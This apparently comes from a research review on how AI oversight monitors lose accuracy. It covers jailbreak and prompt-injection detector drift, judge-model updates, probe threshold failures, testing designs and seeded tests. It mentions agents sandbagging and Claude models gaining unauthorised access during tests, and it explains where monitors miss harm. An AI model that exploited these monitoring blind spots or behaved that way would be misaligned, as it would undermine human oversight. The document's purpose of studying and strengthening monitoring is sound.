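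A monitor can slowly become less accurate as the harmful material it looks for changes. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues trained a detector on one month of prompts from early 2023 to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as new jailbreaks replaced old ones. The data are partly a reconstruction, because the researchers used votes on a website to estimate when people were using most of the jailbreaks.

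Other declines are sudden. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals, with thresholds that flagged 1% of human-written abstracts. Twenty of the versions had predecessors from the same company. A detector trained only on those predecessors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The same approach had caught 99.2% for the release just before Muse-Glimmer.

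Detection depended largely on how much two model versions differed in vocabulary (rank correlation −0.85), not on the detector's age. Detectors became less accurate over time only when a new model wrote differently. A detector trained only on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8, while detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's.

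These detectors were small classifiers that had learned characteristic wording. A language model that follows written instructions should depend less on wording, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) offers some support for this. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol identified who wrote 200 stories from after their training cutoffs about as accurately as they did for the fiction in the main collection. But the same two models wrote the AI stories, so the test did not include a new generation of models.

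A test at launch can also miss a weakness that only matters later. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector for instructions planted in a text to hijack a model that reads it. The detector scored 100% on a random sample held back from its training data, but 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types left out of training. In the random sample, 70% of the items began with the same 50 characters as a training item. A developer who saw only the perfect score would mistake later failures for a decline in accuracy, though the weakness was there from the start.

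The agents being monitored are changing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests of new models in which some of the properties that make monitoring possible weakened faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected.

### Updates to the model behind the monitor

When a provider updates a monitor's underlying model, the monitor can respond differently to the same transcripts. The closest evidence comes from models that grade written work.

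Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the old and new versions of three models the same research proposals and the same instructions. They measured how far apart each version's scores for sound and flawed proposals were, in standard deviations:

| Update | Separation before | Separation after | Main change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 1.88 | 3.17 | More lenient |
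| Gemma 3 to 4 | 1.00 | 3.92 | Possibly stricter |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 93% of proposals got the same score |

The separations come from only 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but the Mistral scores also collapsed on 300 other proposals. The new Mistral version still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal and listed more defects in the flawed ones, but it went wrong when it turned the assessment into a score. When Zhang and Yang repeated the comparison on code reviews, the new version could still tell good from bad. So a developer can't assume that an update is safe for monitoring just because it worked well on another task.

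An update can also change how readily a model approves things. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of scientific papers. Acceptance rates fell by 52 and 53 percentage points between versions, and no paper received a better verdict. Running the same version again changed at most five verdicts, so random variation can't explain the drop. If rejecting a paper corresponds to flagging a transcript, a monitor that changed this way would flag far more transcripts. An equally large change in the other direction would make it miss many more that it should flag.

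Newer versions of a model are not consistently better or worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that grade essays. Agreement with human graders rose after two updates, fell after two and showed no clear change after the fifth. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of MiniMax's models. An update can therefore improve a monitor, but test results from the previous version no longer apply.

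### Classifiers that read a model's internal signals

Some developers also monitor a model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers as it processes text. Probes need little compute and can use information that never appears in a transcript. But a probe is trained on the internal numbers of one version of the model, and an update changes those numbers even if the text stays the same.

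In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how much change such a classifier can tolerate. They used two small Qwen models to turn comments into embeddings, which are lists of about 900 to 1,000 numbers, and trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from them. They then distorted the embeddings to imitate an update, without changing the classifiers.

Sahoo and colleagues measured the damage with ROC-AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Random guessing scores 50%. A distortion they describe as very small cut ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, which corresponds to a drop in sensitivity (d′) from about 1.5 to zero.

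The classifier's confidence scores also gave little sign of the failure. Average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, even though the classifier was doing no better than guessing, and 72% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. An operator would have had to test it on examples with known answers to detect the problem.

However, the distortion was artificial, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may behave differently. The distortion may also have been much larger than they suggest. They say a noise level of 0.02 turns an embedding by about one degree, but their formula adds random noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total displacement is then 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6 of the embedding's length, which turns it by about 31 degrees.

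Real updates do less damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for four purposes, such as recognising harmful requests or personal data. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money, typically lowered AUC by less than one percentage point. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, lowered AUC by at least five points in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left it below 70% in about 14%. Training new probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still contained the information that the old probes no longer read correctly.

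### A threshold that no longer fits

A probe can also fail in practice while its AUC hardly changes, because AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds and an operator uses only one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying models without changing the probes or thresholds. Across 18 comparisons, AUC changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than 90% in another.

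The two most extreme cases both involved Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. Here d′ and c follow from the published rates:

| Update | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model to assistant | 39.6% → 79.1% | 1.01% → 15.12% | 2.06 → 1.84 | 1.29 → 0.11 |
| Assistant, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 1% → about 0.055% | 2.96 → 2.92 | 0.84 → 1.80 |

In the second case, the probe made half as many detections, although its sensitivity barely fell. The cut-off stayed the same, but the scores dropped. The operator would have seen fewer alarms and could easily have mistaken this for a good sign.

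Eight of the ten increases in false alarms came from turning a raw model into an assistant, which is a bigger change than most updates. But false alarms also more than doubled in both comparisons of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, so an ordinary new version can also cause such an increase. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim chose a new threshold using stored harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to within about 2% of its target.

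A monitor that reads transcripts and returns a suspicion score could have the same problem after an update, because the new model's scores may not mean the same thing as the old model's. New kinds of work could also cause the problem if they raise or lower the scores of harmless transcripts.

### Whether to call this a vigilance decrement

A human vigilance decrement depends on how long the observer has been watching, while drift depends on what has changed since the monitor was tested. The two can look the same to an operator, because a monitor that passed its test now misses more. If a new agent arrives in May, a monitor that has processed ten transcripts since January will be as accurate on the new agent's transcripts as an identical monitor that has processed ten million. Rest restored Mackworth's observers, but switching a monitor off from January to September would leave those transcripts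 just as unfamiliar to it.

The signal in Mackworth's test also stayed the same for the whole watch. A closer human parallel is an airport screener who was trained on last year's weapons and now has to find new ones. The screener may miss them even when fully alert.

Drift therefore shouldn't be called a loss of vigilance. That term would lead developers to try remedies such as shorter transcripts and fresh calls, which can't correct a threshold that no longer fits.

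Operators who notice a change still have to find its cause. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines this problem for AI judges and the systems they evaluate. Retesting the monitor on January's transcripts can help. A tired person would do worse on familiar material, and a monitor running on an updated model might do better or worse. But if only the agents and their work have changed, the monitor will do as well on the old transcripts as before, even though it can be missing more of the harm in its current work.

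## How to test a monitor for decline

To find out whether a monitor declines, and why, a developer can test it on matched pairs of transcripts. The transcripts in each pair are identical except for one action by the agent, which is harmful in one (such as copying a customer file to a public folder) and harmless in the other (such as copying the file to a private folder). The developer then changes one condition at a time, such as the length of the transcripts, and runs every pair again. Since nothing else changes, any change in the verdicts beyond normal random variation must come from that condition.

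### What each view predicts

In this table, "monitors do not tire" refers to the assumption that a monitor will do as well in use as it did in a short test. The argument from separate calls implies only the narrower claim that a monitor will treat a given transcript the same way no matter how many it has already judged.

| What the developer changes | Monitors do not tire | They lose vigilance in their own way | The comparison with fatigue misleads |
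|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No change | More misses in longer transcripts | The same misses at every length |
| Position of the harmful action | No change | More misses in some places, often the middle | No change |
| Kind of filler | No change | More misses among similar-looking commands | More errors only if the instructions don't cover the filler |
| Items per context | No change | Verdicts depend on the other items | No change |
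| Share of harmful items in one context | No change | More misses and fewer false alarms when harm is rare | No change |
| Date, with new transcripts | No change | No change at the same length | More misses on new kinds of work |
| A rule saying what to check | No prediction | Fewer misses, but still more in long transcripts | Far fewer misses at every length |

The rule in the bottom row is needed because a monitor can perform equally badly on short and long transcripts. If it catches 60% of harmful actions at both lengths, and giving it the rule raises both figures to 95%, it lacked a procedure from the start. If detection falls from 80% on short transcripts to 50% on long ones without the rule, and from 95% to 65% with it, then both the missing procedure and the transcript length reduce detection.

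All three views predict no change when the developer reruns January's transcripts in June, in separate calls to the same model with the same settings. A change would suggest an update the developer didn't know about.

Longer transcripts also contain more harmless actions that a monitor could mistake for harmful ones. To separate this effect from that of the surrounding text, the developer can mark one action and ask for a verdict on it alone, so that the monitor judges a single action however long the transcript is. If it still does worse in long transcripts, the surrounding text must be making the action harder to judge.

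For the filler test, the developer compares equal amounts of neutral text, ordinary work, and work full of similar commands. For the position test, the developer moves the harmful action and its harmless twin to the same places.

The test of items per context needs more care, because the order of the items affects the verdicts. Li and Ding discuss a remedy from the design of experiments, the Williams square, which is a set of orders in which every item appears equally often in each position and directly follows every other item equally often. Four items need only four batches, in the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, while 30 items need 30 batches. Li and Ding also reassign the items to the letters at random each time they repeat the square.

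Testing every combination of four lengths, three positions, three kinds of filler, three batch sizes, three shares of harmful items and two dates would take 648 conditions, while changing one factor at a time from a standard condition takes 13. The smaller design can miss effects that appear only when factors are combined, so the developer should at least repeat the position test and the rule test at the greatest length.

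### Checking that the test is sound

Even carefully written pairs can give away the answer. Xu found this in an earlier version of the benchmark on leaked customer data. Xu had written 40 pairs of values by hand, each with one value belonging to the customer who asked and one belonging to a different customer. A monitor that saw only one exchange was not supposed to be able to tell a leak from a correct answer. Two leading language models checked the benchmark, and both approved all 40 pairs.

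A simple sign test showed that they were wrong. Xu could rank the two values in 28 of the pairs, and in 25 of those the other customer's value was the larger, higher-tier or later one. If the order had been random, a split at least this uneven would be as unlikely as getting 25 or more of the same side in 28 coin tosses:

p = 2 × (1 + 28 + 378 + 3,276) / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.000027

The numbers in brackets count the ways of choosing zero, one, two or three exceptions among 28 pairs. A monitor could therefore have beaten chance by marking large values as suspicious, even if it couldn't recognize a leak.

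Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings. One model had scored 50% whatever help it received, but reached 79% on the corrected benchmark. Reasoning had appeared to make oversight worse, but the correction reversed that result. Models that saw the customer's true stored value dropped from 90% to 68.2%, because they had partly been relying on the size of the values.

In the corrected version, a program draws two values from the same list and randomly assigns one to the customer. Harmful and harmless actions aren't interchangeable in this way, but a developer can choose everything around them before randomly picking which one to insert. A program should also check the filler. Xu's check found two pieces of filler that happened to contain values from the lists.

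Another check is to train a simple classifier to tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones using only their length, their dates and the wording outside the critical action. If the classifier does better than chance, a monitor could also do so while ignoring the action. Asking a language model whether the transcripts look realistic is not a substitute for this check, because in Xu's case two models agreed and both were wrong.

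### Why the false-alarm rate is essential

The detection rate, H, depends on both sensitivity and the threshold:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

A developer who measures only H can't tell whether a fall in detection comes from a lower d′ or a higher c. Suppose detection drops from 95% in short transcripts to 85% in long ones, and the false-alarm rate in short transcripts is 2%. If that rate stays the same in long transcripts, d′ has fallen from 3.70 to 3.09, but if it falls to 0.4%, only the threshold has moved. Knowing that false alarms never exceed 2% doesn't help, because that is true in both cases.

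If a test doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, a useless monitor can also look good. A monitor that flags 85% of actions regardless of whether they are harmful will catch 85% of the harmful ones, and several of the models Xu tested gave nearly the same verdict whatever they read.

Comparing a monitor across transcript lengths is easier with suspicion scores than with yes/no verdicts. The developer can set the cut-off for each length so that the monitor flags 2% of harmless transcripts, then compare the detection rates. If the detection rate still drops as transcripts get longer, the monitor has lost sensitivity.

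A monitor can also flag a harmful transcript for the wrong reason. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests monitors in two formats. In one, the monitor gives only a yes/no verdict, and in the other, it must also quote its evidence when it reports misbehaviour. The quotation shows whether the monitor found the harmful action or objected to something else. This matters most in long transcripts, which contain more that a monitor might object to. If a monitor notices 60% of harmful actions but also flags 10% of transcripts for unrelated reasons, its measured detection rate will be 64%. But asking for evidence may improve detection, so the developer should also test the format the monitor uses in practice.

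### What to report

For each model and each range of lengths, the developer should publish the number of harmful and harmless transcripts, the detection and false-alarm rates, and d′ and c. Pooling results across models can produce a trend that no single model follows. In Xu's long sessions, for example, the average declined smoothly, but two models collapsed and five did not.

The developer should also count how many individual verdicts changed, because the average can stay the same even when the monitor starts missing transcripts it used to catch. Out of 200 harmful transcripts, a monitor might catch 180 in both January and June, but in June miss 15 that it caught before and catch 15 that it missed. Running the January test twice shows how many verdicts change by chance. If four change between those two runs and 30 change between January and June, the monitor has probably changed.

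### How many tests it takes

The usual formula for the number of tests needed in each condition to tell two rates apart, p₁ and p₂, is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does.

| Change to detect | Tests in each condition |
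|---|---|
| Detection from 95% to 75% | 49 harmful |
| Detection from 95% to 85% | 141 harmful |
| Detection from 95% to 90% | 435 harmful |
| False alarms from 2% to 0.4% | 726 harmless |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly three times as many tests. Using the same harmful actions at both lengths reduces the number needed. If 12% of the actions go from caught to missed and 2% go from missed to caught, about 108 actions are enough to detect the fall in the catch rate from 95% to 85%, whereas two separate sets would need 282 actions in total.

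Explaining a decline takes more tests than detecting one. With 141 harmful and 726 harmless transcripts at each length, a fall in d′ from 3.70 to 3.09 has a standard error of about 0.27, so the test would miss a real loss of that size more than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 50% more transcripts. Even in the smaller test, each model would have to read almost 700 million tokens to get through 867 transcripts of 800,000 tokens each.

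Items judged in a shared context provide less information than the same number judged in separate calls, because a judge can be stricter in one batch than in another. Li and Ding therefore treat the batch as the unit and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole batches. If each batch contains m test items whose verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the required number of tests grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten items per batch and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises from 141 to 268.

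How hard the harmful actions are to detect also matters. In the kind of model that Li and Ding fitted to their judges, a shift in the log-odds changes borderline verdicts most. If a longer transcript lowers the log-odds of detection by 1, the monitor's detection rate falls from 98% to 95% for an easy case and from 73% to 50% for a harder one. Detecting the decline would take about 590 easy cases but only about 70 harder ones. A monitor can therefore appear stable on a test of obvious sabotage even though longer transcripts make it miss far more of the subtle sabotage.

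Even a perfect score on 300 tests can't rule out a miss rate of about 1%, because a monitor that misses 1% of harmful actions still has about a 5% chance of catching all 300. With a perfect score on only 30 tests, the miss rate could be almost 10%.

### Seeded tests in live use

A test before deployment can't show how a monitor will do on next year's agents. An operator can keep measuring with seeded tests, which mix transcripts containing a known harmful action into the monitor's normal stream. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by adding fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

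An airport screener may become more alert when planted targets are common, but a monitor that judges each transcript in a separate call has no record of how many seeded tests it has received. Seeding may still help the people who review its alerts. If five of the 50 transcripts they read each week are seeded, they will see harm far more often than they otherwise would, and research on prevalence suggests that they will miss less of it. The operator can also measure their detection rate, provided nobody tells them which transcripts are seeded until they have judged them.

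Regular seeding can reveal a sudden decline quickly. A monitor with a 95% detection rate that is given 50 seeded tests a week will miss seven or more in about one week out of 85. If its detection rate falls to 85%, it will miss seven or more in about 64% of weeks. An operator who investigates whenever the monitor misses seven or more tests in a week would have an 87% chance of noticing the decline within two weeks.

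These figures mean little if the seeded transcripts don't look like real cases. An invented transcript may have inconsistent dates or an agent that writes like an older model, or the harmful action may have no effect on the rest of the work. The monitor might flag such a transcript because it looks odd, which would inflate the measured detection rate. If 30% of seeded tests contain a giveaway that the monitor always flags, and it catches 60% of the rest, the measured rate will be 72%. The measured rate can also be too low if the monitor classifies a transcript as a drill and reports that no harm was done.

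The operator can test for this problem by seeding harmless transcripts made by the same method. If the monitor flags 10% of them but only 2% of ordinary harmless transcripts, it is reacting to how the operator made the seeded ones. The operator can also give reviewers a mix of real and seeded transcripts and ask them to identify the seeded ones.

Past incidents are realistic test cases, but there are few of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. With only four known incidents, the true detection rate could be as low as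 47% (at 95% confidence). All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so the result is even weaker evidence that the search would detect other kinds of incident.

### What companies disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their offline monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to include harms a misaligned agent might cause. GovAI concludes that outsiders still can't judge how well the monitoring works from what the two companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged, but employees may have flagged only obvious cases.

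GovAI knows of no other company that has published information about its offline monitoring. Google and Meta also use agents internally, and both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's pilot assessment of the risks, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

GovAI makes five recommendations to companies:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment.
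2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring process sends to human reviewers.
3. Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate.
4. Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they are meant to represent.

The first three figures multiply. If a company monitors 95% of its agents' output, flags 90% of synthetic attacks, keeps 70% of those after filtering and escalates 80% of what reviewers see, it will act on about 48% of attacks. Publishing only the 90% figure would make the process look almost twice as effective as it is.

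A monitor can't flag a transcript it never receives, and incomplete coverage has already caused Anthropic to miss an incident. Its first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts that it believed could have involved internet access. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find these transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set that also had access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and the missing set contained the fourth incident.

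Companies that followed GovAI's five recommendations would reveal much more about how well their monitoring works at a given time. But none of the recommendations includes reporting a false-alarm rate or results by transcript length, so a company could follow all five without showing whether its monitor declines.

Outside reviewers can help fill these gaps, but only as far as a company gives them access. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument about misalignment. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors themselves. A reviewer who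 has only a company's report can check its reasoning but has to take any detection rates in it as given.

Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to the company's comments. They took on the review before Anthropic published an update on its work with independent evaluators, and they did not have the level of access described there. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

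## What reduces the decline, and at what cost

Most remedies researchers have tried on AI monitors are meant for long transcripts. Reminders and extra training have so far helped mainly with obvious harm. Splitting a transcript into pieces can help with subtle harm too, but it can also multiply false alarms. When a monitor's verdicts depend on the other items in its context, the most reliable remedy is to judge each item in a separate call. Drift requires regular retesting and new thresholds.

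### Reminders, repeated checks and more reasoning

Martin and Roger's monitors could recognise an obviously harmful command when the transcript ended right after it. This suggested that the monitors lost track of what to look for as they read on, so Martin and Roger inserted a reminder after every tool call to look for harmful actions. The monitors then caught more of the obvious commands, but the reminders did not help with the subtle firewall cases when 300,000 tokens of harmless work surrounded them. Without precise false-alarm rates, it is unclear whether part of the gain came from a lower threshold for raising an alarm.

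A 30-token reminder after each of 2,000 tool calls would lengthen an 800,000-token transcript by only 7.5%. Reminders resemble the brief interruptions that reduced the decline in Jenkins's experiment, but unlike an interruption, which gives a person a rest, a reminder gives the model more to read.

Martin and Roger also ran the monitor at several points in the agent's work, each time giving it everything the agent had done so far. A harmful action is then near the end of at least one reading, where monitors detect it more easily. More frequent checks worked better. Human observers, such as radar operators, can't replay a watch from the beginning.

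If a monitor checks a transcript of T tokens at m evenly spaced points, rereading from the start each time, it reads T(m + 1)/2 tokens. Sixteen checks of an 800,000-token transcript come to 6.8 million tokens. Caching, in which providers reuse stored computation, makes this much cheaper. According to Xie and Alanwar, Anthropic and OpenAI charge at most a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on current models. At that price, the 16 checks would cost about as much as reading 1.4 million new tokens, provided the text stays in the cache between checks.

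Extended reasoning usually raised detection in Martin and Roger's tests, and it adds relatively little to the cost of monitoring long transcripts. Even if a reasoning token cost five times as much as an input token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would add only about 6% to the cost of reading an 800,000-token transcript. The same reasoning would make the verdict on a 10,000-token transcript six times as expensive. The closest human parallel is letting observers set their own pace, as mammogram readers do.

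### Splitting a transcript into windows

A developer can split a long transcript into pieces, called windows, and have the monitor judge each one in a separate call. This is the closest equivalent to giving a human observer a rest break or rotating observers.

In a small experiment, GPT-4.1 mini caught some misbehaviour when it read transcripts in windows of 20 messages that it had missed when it read them whole. The experiment used 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from METR's collection. The agent behaved normally in 293 of them and sandbagged or gave up in the others, usually because researchers had told it to. The model scored each transcript as a whole and then window by window, and the highest window score counted as the final verdict. In three of the six categories of misbehaviour, using windows recovered 93%, 86% and 45% of the missed cases. Neither method caught any of the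 70 cases in two other categories.

The windows raised no false alarms in that experiment. A monitor that sometimes flags harmless text will raise more of them, however, because each window is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a developer splits an 800,000-token transcript into 16 windows of 50,000 tokens, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows. If its errors are independent, the share of harmless transcripts with at least one flag is

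1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 14.9%

A company that monitors a million transcripts a week would then get about 149,000 false alerts instead of 10,000. The number would be lower if the errors tended to fall in the same transcripts, for example because one agent's unusual but legitimate work triggered several flags.

To bring the total false-alarm rate back down to 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only 0.063% of windows. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions at a 1% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 3.61, and at the stricter threshold it would catch about 65%. Splitting the transcript into windows would then be worthwhile only if a single reading of the whole transcript, also at a 1% false-alarm rate, caught less than that. Repeated checks of a growing transcript have the same problem, though probably a smaller one, because the readings share most of their text and are likely to share errors.

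Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this trade-off in probes that looked for requests for help with cyberattacks. Most had trained only on short prompts, and the researchers then tested them on very long ones, in which the request came with whole collections of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The results depended on how the probe combined its readings from different parts of the prompt:

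| How the probe reached its score | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0% |
| Highest average in any window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest scores of single tokens | 0% | 44.0% |
| Weighted average, with training on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a short harmful request, while picking out single tokens gives harmless text hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger an alarm. The probe in the third row flagged only 1.9% of ordinary short prompts. Using ten-token windows largely avoided both problems. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Some of the misses in the first row may also be due to the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues chose using short prompts. That probe raised no false alarms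 on long prompts, so a lower threshold for them might have caught some of the harmful requests it missed.

A second check can remove some false alarms. Kramár and colleagues used a cascade, in which a cheap probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the difference in errors was within the margin of uncertainty. A developer could also send each flagged window, with the surrounding text, to a stronger monitor. If that monitor dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct flags, false alarms in the example of 16 windows would fall from 14.9% to 1.5%, and detection would fall from 90% to 85.5%.

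A stronger model may need windows less. When Kramár and colleagues had language models judge the prompts directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of the short harmful prompts and 6% of the long ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 11% and 55%. But the task was to find a harmful request from a user, often at the very start or end of the prompt. That may be easier than finding one harmful action among thousands of similar ones.

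### When the evidence spans several windows

Splitting a transcript into windows doesn't help if no single window contains enough evidence of harm. If a fifth of harmful transcripts are like this, a monitor that misses all of them and catches 90% of the others has an overall detection rate of 72%.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate this loss from two others. They define a system's "fidelity" as the share of the ideal score that it keeps, and write it as a product:

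ρ = ρ(task) × ρ(combining) × ρ(model)

The first factor falls when splitting the text destroys connections between its parts. The second falls when the system combines the partial answers badly, and the third when the model makes mistakes within a piece. Smaller pieces usually raise the third factor but can lower the first. If the factors are 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the system scores 68% of the ideal, and a perfect model would raise that only to 76%.

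Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested five models on texts of 128,000 tokens, split into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000. Splitting generally helped with answering questions, summarising and finding a number by its rank in a list, such as the second-smallest. It made little difference to looking up a stored value, and splitting worked worst when the model had to identify an unnamed speaker from clues throughout a script. Overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens helped little. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the best piece sizes may differ now, but the three kinds of loss don't depend on the model.

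The number task also shows why a monitor should return more than a verdict for each window. To find the second-smallest number in the whole list, the monitor needs the two smallest numbers from each piece, because the two smallest overall might be in the same piece. Similarly, if an agent copies a customer file, the call that reads that window should record where the copy went, even if the copying looks harmless. If the agent later makes that location public, a later call can then detect that the file has been exposed.

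*Lost in Decomposition* (2026) also found that methods that split documents do worse when the parts depend strongly on each other. It proposes estimating this dependence for each document and splitting only where it is weak. A monitor could do the same, but it would have to judge how strongly the steps of a transcript depend on each other before knowing which steps matter.

Shortening the context helps AI agents too. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) examined seven ways of managing the context of agents that search for information. In long contexts, these agents tended to give up or offer uncertain wrong answers well before they ran out of space. The methods kept the agents searching by reducing the context's maximum length. A separate approach, running several attempts at once and filtering them by how the agents behaved, raised performance by 2.6% to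 4.9%. A monitor reads a fixed transcript and can't search further, so these gains may not carry over.

### A ledger of facts

*Paranoid Monitors* proposes dividing the work by function instead of by length. One model reads the whole transcript as a neutral "log parser" and writes a ledger, a structured list of the relevant facts. A second model sees only the ledger and assigns the suspicion score. For a payment, the ledger might contain the address the user specified and the address the agent used, so the second model can compare them without reading 50,000 tokens of emails.

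With the ledger, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for harmful and harmless transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens differed by more than 1.5 points for most of the four violations. Without it, the difference was near zero. The ledger helped all seven models detect payments from a forbidden budget category, but the weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex tasks.

The share of harmful transcripts a monitor would catch depends on the spread of its scores as well as the gap of 1.5. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of one point, d′ is 1.5 and the monitor would catch about 20% at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the standard deviation is half a point, d′ is 3 and the monitor would catch about 75% at the same false-alarm rate.

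The improvement also may not come entirely from separating the two stages. The researchers gave the first model a different extraction instruction for each violation, specifying what kind of fact to record, but gave the ordinary monitor only general instructions. These specific instructions are similar to the rule that improved detection in *The Oversight Gap*. A fairer comparison would give a single-stage monitor the same specific instruction.

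The one clear benefit of the neutral wording was that it avoided the ordinary monitor's refusals to judge split payments. But the resulting ledger sometimes made the payments look so ordinary that the second model gave them a low score. The plant operators' logs that Bainbridge criticised had a similar weakness. A ledger that lists three payments of $3,100 also needs to record that the user had forbidden a payment of $9,500.

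Using one ledger costs slightly more than an ordinary reading, because the second model's input is short. But covering four kinds of violation with separate instructions takes four readings of the full transcript. If the transcript comes before the instruction, so that the provider can cache it, the four readings cost about 1.3 times as much as one.

### Training on long transcripts

In preliminary tests, Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks of up to 65,000 tokens. One set of training examples was genuine transcripts with a harmful command inserted, much like their test with obvious commands. The model improved greatly on that test, but its gain on the subtle firewall cases was not statistically significant.

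The other training set used artificial logs, such as records of company spending, with a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases. Training on it made the model slightly better on the obvious commands but worse on the firewall cases, and making the logs more varied did not solve the problem. Martin and Roger concluded that neither set was good enough for training a monitor. Still, the large gain on the near-identical test suggests that the model could find more than it normally did.

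This resembles the benefit people get from practising with frequent signals, except that a monitor has to recognise harms that were not in its training. A developer also has to repeat the training whenever a new model replaces the old one.

### Voting and single-item calls

When many items share a context, a developer can judge each batch in several orders and take the majority verdict on each item. Xie and Alanwar looked at verdicts that changed between two random batchings and measured how many would still change after such a vote. With three orders, 71% to 76% of the changes remained. Nine orders reduced this to 52% to 60%, but required nine times as many model calls as a single order.

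Reordering a batch averages out the effects of position and order, but each item keeps the same neighbours. Voting across different batches also removes the effect of neighbours. Even so, the majority vote of 15 random batches disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8.4% to 17.8% of items, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for one batch. Adjusting the threshold so that batches flagged as many items as single calls did still left about four-fifths of the 15-batch disagreement. Most of that disagreement was therefore about particular items rather than a general tendency to flag more or less.

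Majority votes were no help to the students who classified blood cells, either.

Xie and Alanwar advise judging ambiguous items one per call and caching the instructions. Judging items separately prevents other items from affecting a verdict, but does not necessarily make the verdict more accurate. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the majority verdict across 15 batches differed from the single-item verdict, the majority verdict matched the human label more than half the time.

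If the instructions have S tokens, each item has L tokens, and cached text costs a fraction c of the normal price, the input cost per item is

- cS + L for single calls with cached instructions
- S/k + L for batches of k items without a cache

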